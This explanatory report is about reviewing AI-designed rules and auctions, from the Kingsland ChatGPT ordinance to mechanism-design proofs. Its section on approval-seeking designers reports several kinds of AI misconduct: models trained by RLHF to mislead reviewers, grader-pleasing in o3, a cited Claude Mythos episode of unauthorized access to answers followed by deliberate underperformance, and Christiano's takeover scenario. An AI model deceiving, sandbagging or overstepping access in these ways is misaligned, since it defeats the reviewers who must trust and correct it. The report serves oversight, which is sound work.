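# Checking AI-designed institutions and mechanisms before deployment

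## What AI-designed rules and markets are, and how they reach a decision-maker

AI systems now propose rules such as auction formats, tax schedules, voting procedures and city ordinances. Some of these proposals are what economists call mechanisms, sets of rules that turn what participants report or do into an outcome, such as who gets a good and who pays for it. Others are institutions, which last longer and include the bodies that apply, enforce and amend the rules. In both cases, the designer is the AI system that produces the proposal, and the reviewer is the person or body that decides whether to adopt it. The reviewer has to find out what the rules will do before they take effect.

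Sometimes nobody tries. The best-documented case comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people.

### Kingsland

On December 23, 2025, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT another Georgia county's proposed data center rules and asked it to write a new ordinance for his city. ChatGPT returned a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3-0 the following March. Before the vote, one member praised the work but admitted to not knowing who had done it. This account comes from Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), for which the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to local governments. Most produced little or nothing, but Spell handed over his entire ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all on a free account.

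The data center ordinance was no exception. Some chatbot sessions lasted about three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda, according to a summary of Hsieh's reporting in AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). An anti-discrimination policy came from one prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody told the council before it voted that a chatbot had written the text. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review and that the city uses a draft as written if it needs no editing.

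The drafts contained ordinary municipal rules and ordinary mistakes. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that the data center ordinance confined major facilities to industrial zones, set them back 500 feet from residential zoning in most cases, required closed-loop cooling, and limited noise and generator testing. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes that the ordinance allowed large data centers in "heavy industrial" zones, which do not exist in Kingsland's code. A separate water ordinance set a $25 annual fee that the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge. The city also held no public hearing on the data center rules. Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft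 a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the city manager apologized for a procedural oversight and that the council eventually rescinded the ordinance.

Kingsland is an easy case in that anyone who knew the zoning code and read the ordinance slowly would have caught the missing district, though it seems that hardly anyone read it that way. Proposals are harder to check when a careful reader finds nothing wrong but the rule still doesn't work as intended.

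### Other routes to a reviewer

Kingsland's route, from a busy official's chat window to a vote, is one of several. At the US Department of Transportation, senior officials pushed for AI drafting. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, the department's general counsel said that getting a draft rule from Google's Gemini model should take no more than 20 minutes, and that "we want good enough" rather than a very good rule. A staff member said that the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the paperwork, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

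Outside vendors also supply drafts and analysis. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use one company's AI system to find regulations to streamline, aiming to cut regulation by a third. She found no regulation that limits the use of AI in writing laws. *AI-Generated Law* (Schneier, 2025) describes a more ambitious plan in the United Arab Emirates for a Regulatory Intelligence Office, in which AI would regularly suggest updates to the country's laws.

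The lawyers of the House Office of Legislative Counsel act as a filter for Congress by turning members' ideas into statutory text, and they are under strain. One anonymous adviser to the office told Politico that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch, an estimate relayed in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Requests to the office rose only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months of the current Congress compared with the last, so if AI is adding to the load, it is probably by making each draft take longer. The office's lawyers are also less experienced on average than they were a few years ago, which would slow them down with or without AI. No bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written.

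### What a reviewer can check depends on the proposal

Some proposals are entirely mathematical. If an auction's rules specify who wins and what everyone pays for every possible set of bids, the auction is a function. Questions such as whether a bidder can gain by lying then have definite answers, which somebody may be able to prove. Auctions learned by neural networks are proposals of this kind.

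A tax schedule's brackets and rates are also exact numbers, but its effects depend on how people change their work, saving and reporting when the rates change. A proof can cover only a model of the taxpayers, but a reviewer can vary the numbers and observe the response in a simulation or trial. AI researchers have produced tax schedules this way, by training a planner on simulated workers, and have trained redistribution rules to win the votes of human players.

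Some rules are written in ordinary language, such as the Kingsland ordinance. It let the city manager waive the closed-loop cooling requirement, so how much water a data center may use depends partly on what one official thinks is reasonable. No one can prove a theorem about a rule like this until someone fixes an interpretation. The useful checks are comparing the rule with existing law and deliberately searching for loopholes, meaning actions that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a paper on rules for cooperation among AI agents, notes that research on computer-aided mechanism design mostly assumes explicit payoffs and a finite list of actions, while many actual rules consist of text and procedure.

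Real proposals often combine a core that a mathematician can verify with other provisions that a guarantee about the core does not cover. For example, a law that sets up an auction might have several pages outside that core about who may bid and who hears complaints.

It also matters whether the AI system stays in use after the rules are adopted. Kingsland's ordinance was a fixed text once the council had voted, and ChatGPT played no part in applying it. Albania, by contrast, plans to use an AI system in running its public tenders. In a press conference published by the Media and Information Agency as *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that a system called Diella would gather companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, handle the technical specifications, calculate the spending limit for each tender and evaluate the offers.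 He promised that every step would be traceable and that anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand. This is still a plan, with a first test possible in 2027 and use possible in 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026).

A reviewer can read all of a fixed rule before approving it, but approving an AI-operated rule means approving future decisions made by software that somebody may update. If somebody updates the software, test results from before adoption go out of date. The right to a manual review is also a more important protection than it would be under a fixed rule.

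### Mechanism design in brief

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backward from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz and writes that learning AI systems arrived in 2023, both as designers of mechanisms and as participants in them.

The central difficulty is private information. Suppose a water authority has one permit to give out and three farms want it. The permit is worth $10,000 to Farm A, $8,000 to Farm B and $5,000 to Farm C. The authority wants to give it to the farm that values it most, but only the farms know these figures, and they will report whatever suits them.

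The best bid for each farm depends on the pricing rule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two buyers and a single asset, and the same reasoning applies to the three farms. If the highest bidder gets the permit at a fixed price of 4, all three farms want it, and each has reason to bid an enormous amount because a higher bid doesn't raise the price. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, each farm has reason to bid less than the permit is worth to it. Farm A gains nothing by winning at 10, so it will bid less and hope to win anyway. If it bids 7 and Farm B bids 7.5, the permit goes to Farm B even though Farm A values it more.

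A second-price auction removes both temptations. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. To see why a farm's best strategy is then to bid its true value, take any farm with true value $v$ and let $p$ be the highest bid among its rivals. The farm's bid affects whether it wins, but if it wins, it pays $p$ regardless of what it bid.

- If $v$ is above $p$, an honest bid wins and gains $v - p$. Any other bid above $p$ gains exactly the same, and a bid below $p$ throws the gain away.
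- If $v$ is below $p$, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. The only way to change the result is to bid above $p$, win, and pay more than the permit is worth.

The farm does not need to guess what the others will do, because honesty is at least as good as any alternative in every case. This property is truthfulness; economists also call it strategy-proofness or dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Write $u_i(b_i, b_{-i})$ for what participant $i$ gains, measured at its true value $v_i$, when it bids $b_i$ and the others bid $b_{-i}$. A mechanism is truthful if

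$$u_i(v_i, b_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, b_{-i})$$

for every participant, every true value, every possible lie and every combination of the others' bids. The "every" is what makes the property valuable to a reviewer, and also what makes it hard to confirm by trying examples.

Regret measures how far a mechanism falls short. It is the most that a participant could gain by misreporting, given the others' reports:

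$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{b_i} u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, b_{-i})$$

When the winner pays its own bid and the other farms bid honestly, Farm A gains 0 with an honest bid of 10 and almost 2 with a bid just above 8, so its regret is about 2. Its regret in the second-price auction is 0. A truthful mechanism has zero regret for every bidder, whatever the bidders' true values.

Guarantees like this are rare and depend on what Tacchetti and colleagues call strong assumptions, including that bidders are rational. Real bidders may misunderstand or distrust the rule.

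### The permit auction

Now suppose an AI designer sends the water authority the following proposal. The three farms submit sealed bids. The highest bidder gets the permit and pays the second-highest bid. The authority divides the full payment equally among all three farms, including the winner. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, Farm A wins and pays 8, and each farm receives a rebate of 8/3, or about 2.67.

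| Farm | Value of permit | Bid | Pays | Rebate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

This would appeal to a reviewer because the authority wants the water used well and has no wish to raise revenue from farmers. An auction that took 8 out of the district would look like a new tax. Economists use the term "budget balance" for the requirement that the organizer end up with no surplus. Tacchetti and colleagues note that governments often want it when the aim is to give a license to the right recipient, such as one to build a hospital or a park. Here the farms that lose the auction also gain something. The three net gains add up to 10, the full value of the permit to the farm that values it most, so none of that value leaves the district.

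A board member can also verify the claim "all money returned to the farms" during the meeting by adding up the three rebates. They can't use the table to verify that the farms will bid 10, 8 and 5, because the table is based on the assumption that they will.

### Why reading the rules is not enough

People respond to rules, so a reviewer can't judge a new rule by assuming they will behave as they do now. Kingsland's ordinance allowed major data centers on light industrial land with a special permit. Raw Story reports that eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centers. According to News4JAX, he sought light industrial zoning. He may have planned the project anyway, and he withdrew the request in May after the commander of a nearby submarine base urged the city to hold off. But landowners could tell from the ordinance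 which zoning to request, and a council that meant to restrain data centers might have wanted to consider who would request it.

A rule's effect also depends on other rules. The phrase "heavy industrial" is a defect only when the zoning code lacks that category. The Next Web describes a subtler example from federal drafting, a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal program. The definition reads well, so a reviewer has to know who the program was for to see the harm.

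An auction that works well once may work badly when the same bidders meet every year, because they can base their bids on what happened before. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study of bidding algorithms in repeated auctions, in which collusion emerged more often when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid. Novikov reports that language models that set prices have also arrived at prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. These results are about software, and farmers may behave differently. But an analysis of a single round, or a trial that ended after one auction, would have missed the problem in both cases.

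The last difficulty is size. Economists worked out the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item more than 40 years ago, but they have only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items, and the computation required grows exponentially as bidders' values are described in more detail. A council therefore cannot be expected to judge a large auction by intuition. Mistakes also affect more people at larger scale, from one city's water customers if a fee is wrong in Kingsland to the whole country if the error is in a federal rule.

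A reviewer therefore needs a sequence of checks, starting with requirements written before any proposal arrives. The reviewer then uses proof where the rules are mathematical and simulated participants where they are not, and deliberately attacks the rules. A limited real-world trial, a review by experts with AI assistance, and a staged, reversible decision follow. These checks are all harder to trust if training has rewarded the designer for getting proposals approved, so that problem needs to be addressed first.

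## What happens to a check when the designer is rewarded for passing it

Most checks measure a proxy, such as a score in a simulation or a vote by a committee, that stands in for what a reviewer cares about. A proxy is useful as long as the proposals that do well on it also tend to be good. Goodhart's law is the observation that this connection tends to break down once people start optimizing for the proxy.

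An approval-seeking designer is an AI system that training or selection has favored for getting its proposals accepted. It need not intend to deceive anyone. In the permit auction, three different designers could have sent the water authority the table in which every dollar comes back to the farms.

In one case, the vendor had the AI write 1,000 drafts in good faith, scored them all on the authority's own worksheet, and submitted the top scorer. The worksheet's scores contain errors, and a draft that is scored too high is more likely to win. The winning score is therefore too high, but the check is still informative, and the authority can correct the score if it knows roughly how error-prone the worksheet is.

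Another designer was trained with a reward each time a board approved its work. This training changes the drafts it writes. If boards liked balanced tables, the designer produces balanced tables, whether or not real farms would bid what the tables assume. It may not distinguish internally between a good auction and one that boards like. The worksheet's track record is not much help in checking this designer's proposals, because that record comes from proposals that nobody had tuned to the worksheet.

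The last designer knowingly misleads. It leaves out what it has worked out about how the farms would really bid, because the board might otherwise say no. Its errors are wherever it expects the authority not to look, so repeating the same check more carefully may find nothing. It may also behave well as long as it expects to be tested. The authority needs checks whose content this designer can't predict.

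AI safety researchers make a related distinction between reward-seekers, which want a high score on their current task, and schemers, which go along with training to protect some longer-term aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are also plausible and carry different risks. A designer that knowingly misleads could be either. Unlike a pure reward-seeker, a schemer might care what the auction does after the vote, so the authority would also have to check whom the rules end up favoring.

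### How much a winning score overstates

Suppose that a check's score is the proposal's true value plus an error, $S = V + E$, and that value and error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the winning proposal's true value averages about 2.3.

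| Drafts | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Picking the draft with the top score is still a good idea in this model. The winner of 1,000 drafts is much better than an average draft, though it falls short of the 3.24 that the truly best draft would average. But a reviewer who takes the winner's score of 4.6 as its true quality will overrate it. Unlimited resubmission has much the same effect, except that the reviewer does the scoring.

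Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one will be too high on average. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0 and the errors are standard normal, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options the figure is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse is milder when one option is far better than the rest, because errors then rarely change which option has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results for that case, but the pattern remained.

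The remedy is to shrink every score toward what the reviewer would have expected before seeing it. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true value of a proposal that scores $s$ is

$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{1 + \sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ this halves every score and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some checks are noisier than others. A proposal that scores 4 in a rough simulation with $\sigma = 2$ is worth 0.8 on average, while one that scores 2 on a better check with $\sigma = 1$ is worth 1. A noisy check also inflates the winner's score. The best of 1,000 drafts would score about 7.2 on the rough simulation and be worth only about 1.4.

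All of this assumes that huge errors are very rare. When errors follow a normal distribution, an extreme score most likely comes from a good proposal combined with a lucky error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, it most likely comes from one enormous error on an ordinary proposal. Suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much fatter tails. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts typically scores in the hundreds, but its expected true value is under 0.01, so the reviewer would do about as well by picking a draft at random. Past a certain point, searching through more drafts makes the result worse, because it turns up bigger errors without turning up better proposals.

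The size of a possible scoring error depends on the check. A panel that marks proposals from 1 to 10 can be off by at most 9 points, but a simulation with a bug that creates money can be off by 300, and a designer searching for high scores may find that bug. Halving every score won't help much with an error that large, so the reviewer has to treat an extremely high score as a reason to inspect the check.

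A check's errors are dangerous when they vary between proposals, because a search can exploit the differences. If a scorer overrates everything by the same amount, however large, picking the top score does no harm, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi also compares what different kinds of search can find. Choosing the best of many drafts can only return something the system could already write. If a trick that fools the check turns up once in a million drafts, a vendor who generates 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. Training can make the system produce the same trick routinely.

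Rewriting the system's instructions can have the same effect, without any retraining. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automated change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favored. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that did not change.

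### When winning votes was the point

Optimizing for approval can also go well. The best example in rule design is *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), in which Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system at DeepMind to write a redistribution rule that people would vote for.

The game has four players and runs for ten rounds under each rule. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the condition. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

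The AI's rule had three main rivals. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they gave, so a poor player who gives everything receives more than a rich one who gives half. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and each poor player, who has 2 coins, puts in both. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and the rules divide it very differently.

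| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Voters may reject any of these rules. Equal shares encourage free riding, and the libertarian rule preserves inequality. A rule that takes too much from the rich player gives that player a reason to stop contributing, which shrinks the fund for everyone.

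Koster and colleagues first recorded several thousand people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error toward higher reward, to find a rule that won the imitators' votes. They tested the rule on new groups of people, added the new data to the imitators' training and repeated the cycle. For the final comparisons, new groups played for real money, with ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. Each player then voted on which rule to play under again. The chance of getting a rule equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

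| Rival | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| AI rule trained on rational simulated players | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 63% |

The AI's rule won 64.5 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule when all players started with 10 coins, but only 47.4 percent, a statistical tie, under the most unequal conditions. The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. The human referees, who competed in only one condition, had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poor players too little for giving generously.

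For a reviewer, the most useful comparison is the rule trained on rational simulated players, which maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. The training method was otherwise the same. When players started unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poor players, who held three of the four votes. Among real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone, including the poor players, ended up with less. The rule had won its simulated elections but lost the real ones. Koster and colleagues discovered the failure only because they tested the rule on people who had played no part in the training.

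Koster and colleagues' result is good evidence that people who have lived under two rules, with some money at stake, can prefer the one written by a machine. But the session took only 20 to 30 minutes. The players were strangers recruited online in Britain and the United States, and chance alone decided who was rich. Nobody could hide coins, lobby for a different rule or leave for another group. Players saw only the payouts, not the rule. And because poor players outnumbered the rich one whenever starting amounts differed, a majority vote is weak evidence of whether the minority got a fair deal. The researchers acknowledge that their method could favor majorities over minorities, and they reject using it as a form of AI government.

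The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the reviewer's problem. Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that the players preferred, and the players' votes measured that preference directly. The water authority wants the permit to go to the farm that will use it best, which a board's vote measures much less directly.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) extended the approach in *HCMD-zero*, using the same game. Their system trained by competing for votes against copies of itself, without exposure to any rival rule, over seven cycles that involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. New participants preferred the resulting rule to a strong baseline. The rule also came to reward and punish players more sharply during training, so a reviewer who had studied an early version would have known only roughly what the final one did.

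### When approval was only a proxy

A board that judges an auction from a table is more like the reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Wen and colleagues asked whether this improves the answers or only makes people more likely to accept them.

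The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using tests they could write and run themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. In one version of the reading task, the model's reward was based on judgments of similar arguments, and in the other it was based on general preferences about chatbot responses.

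| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely moved. In the first row, the reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

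Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by starting to argue for one choice and ending up with the other. After training, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The programming result is even more relevant to rule design. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their students usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write wrong programs that also passed the students' own tests, although it had never seen those tests. Its programs also became harder to read, which made the students rely on testing even more. If a board always checks whether the rebates add up, a designer could similarly learn to write flawed rules that pass that check.

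No one had asked the model to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A test for knowing deception may therefore miss a designer that has only learned, through training, to make persuasive mistakes.

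The study's estimate of the size of the effect is now mostly of historical interest. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the reviewers had minutes rather than the weeks a council has. Reviewers with more time and better tools would surely catch some of these errors, but current models can also argue and write code far better than these could.

### Good behavior that depends on the grader

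Newer evidence shows training pushing models toward their grader's preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts from the problem that a model whose goal is to do the right thing and a model whose goal is to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. No reviewer can tell them apart by watching them do well, and further training doesn't separate them because both already earn full marks.

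Højmark and colleagues address this by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behavior shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because in an early version that described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the correct one.

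They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model must either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to get the work done. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late version's rate was already close to 87 percent before it had seen any documents, which means its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, not because the documents taught it to break promises.

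In a separate experiment on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly coding, and the trend in o3 appeared on only some of them. OpenAI did not release the versions they studied. Nobody has yet run this test on a system that designs auctions or drafts laws. But their explanation for the trend, that working out what the grader rewards helps almost everywhere, should apply to rule design as well.

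The method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means. Some cases look like knowing deception. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who investigates only exceptionally high scores would miss a designer that did this.

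A water authority can't retrain a vendor's model on invented memos, but it could ask for the same auction twice, state different approval criteria each time, and see whether the factual claims about the farms' bids change too. That would be a weaker test, because a capable model may recognize the stated criteria as a test and respond to that instead. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt for this reason.

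### Could whole institutions drift this way?

The examples so far concern one designer and one reviewer. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that the same thing could happen across society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and how well they can achieve other goals.

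Two of Christiano's examples are institutions. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security could end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Legislation aimed at seeming to solve problems could end up undermining people's ability to notice problems. At first people notice when the measures diverge from what they want, and patch them. Christiano worries that the system eventually becomes too complex for people to work out patches by reasoning. They then have to find patches by trial and error, which means optimizing another measure. He also describes a worse case, in which some systems seek influence for themselves. If people give more power to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to get power.

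An early reply, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, suggests that new optimization methods do produce absurd results, but that people notice and stop. Its example is George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. Dantzig let a computer choose his diet and told his wife to serve whatever it came up with. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

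Commenting on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow drift could last. He argued that if people have fairly trustworthy AI systems, they will use them to build better ones and undo the manipulation. If they have lost the power to do that, the result will be a near-total loss of control. He also thought the post's mild tone hid how violent that ending could be, with AI systems taking over military power. Christiano accepted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, but he wanted to draw attention to the earlier period, when people could still act. He also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

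Other commenters questioned whether the problem was new. One wrote that companies and governments have always chased what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong with current methods, which mostly try many things and do more of what works. He was not claiming that AI must have this problem. Another commenter expected AI to improve human reasoning, so that people could keep up.

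Much of this disagreement is about whether reviewers' ability to recognize a bad proposal will keep pace with designers' ability to make one look good. Wen and colleagues found a small case in which it didn't, where reviewers accepted wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them. Dantzig's case was easier. He had forgotten to tell the computer that the food had to be edible, but he knew this well enough to reject the vinegar immediately. Few people on a water board know auctions that well, and they are more likely to notice what is missing from a proposal if they have worked out what they need before they see a persuasive one.

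## Writing down what the proposal must achieve before seeing it

A specification is the written list of properties and limits that a proposal must satisfy. The water authority should finish its specification before it asks any AI system for an auction. The work goes in this order:

1. Name everyone the rules will affect, including people who take no part in them. For the permit, that means the town downstream as well as the three farms.
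2. List what the rules must achieve, and which outcomes would rule out a proposal however well it did otherwise.
3. Choose a measure and a threshold for each item.
4. Record who chose them and why.
5. Date and publish the document, then invite submissions. If the board later finds a mistake, it can publish a correction and ask for new proposals.

A first draft might look like this.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Set by |
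|---|---|---|---|
| The farm that values the permit most gets it | Winner's value compared with the highest value | Equal in every case | Board |
| No farm gains by misreporting | Regret | 0 in every case | Board's economist |
| No farm loses by taking part | Net gain | At least 0 | Farms |
| The money stays in the district | Share of the payment returned to the farms | 100% | Farms |
| Forbidden: the town runs short of water | River flow at the town's intake | Never below the legal minimum | Town engineer |

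The designer shouldn't write the requirements, because it could choose ones that its proposal already meets. Even if it doesn't try to do this, it will probably leave the same things out of the requirements that it left out of the rules.

Something similar has happened between human institutions in France. The national family benefits fund calculates housing benefits for more than 5.5 million recipients, which cost about €18 billion a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, interviewed ten officials in the ministries that supervise the fund. The ministries can't see the fund's source code and don't have the expertise to inspect it. The fund chooses the improvement targets that the ministries set for it, and if it says it can't program a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. This can happen without bad faith when one side has most of the technical knowledge,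 as an AI designer would with a water board. The board could still ask a second AI system with no stake in the outcome which groups or harms the board has missed, and then decide for itself what to add.

### The usual formal properties

Economists have standard definitions for several of these requirements. Let $x$ be the outcome, $v_i(x)$ its value to participant $i$, and $t_i$ the amount $i$ pays (negative if $i$ receives money). The participant's net gain is $u_i = v_i(x) - t_i$, which we set to 0 for anyone who stays out.

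| Property | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $x$ maximizes $\sum_i v_i(x)$ | The permit goes to the farm that values it most |
| Individual rationality | $u_i \ge 0$ for every $i$ | No farm would do better by staying out |
| Budget balance | $\sum_i t_i = 0$ | The authority neither keeps money nor adds any |
| Stability | No pair $i, j$ with $j \succ_i \mu(i)$ and $i \succ_j \mu(j)$ | No two participants would both rather have each other than the partners they got |

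Stability matters for rules that match participants, such as doctors with hospitals. Here $\mu(i)$ is the partner the rules give to $i$, and $j \succ_i k$ means that $i$ prefers $j$ to $k$. If $j \succ_i \mu(i)$ and $i \succ_j \mu(j)$, doctor $i$ and hospital $j$ prefer each other to their assigned partners and have a reason to make a private deal. Efficiency, as defined here, ignores how the participants divide the gains.

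### Impossibility theorems as a first screen

Economists have proved that no mechanism can have certain combinations of these properties. If a vendor claims such a combination, the claim is wrong or depends on an unstated assumption. Before reviewing the rest of the proposal, the reviewer can ask which condition of the theorem doesn't hold.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that truthfulness, efficiency and budget balance can't in general all hold at once. Their theorem is the one that applies to the permit auction, and its proof is short for three farms whose values could be any amount.

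With the other bids fixed, a farm's payment can depend on whether it wins, but not on its own bid in any other way. Otherwise the farm would choose whichever bid got the same result for less money. The farm therefore pays one amount if it wins and another if it loses. A truthful farm wants to win when its value is above the difference between these amounts, and efficiency requires it to win when its value is above the highest rival bid, so the difference must equal the highest rival bid. Every truthful and efficient auction is therefore a second-price auction plus a rebate to each farm that doesn't depend on that farm's own bid.

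To return all the money, the rebates must add up to the second-highest value $s$, whatever the farms' values $a$, $b$ and $c$ are:

$$s(a,b,c) = r_A(b,c) + r_B(a,c) + r_C(a,b)$$

The eight cases in which every value is 0 or 1 are enough to show that no such rebates exist.

| Values with an even number of 1s | Second-highest | Values with an odd number of 1s | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
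| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
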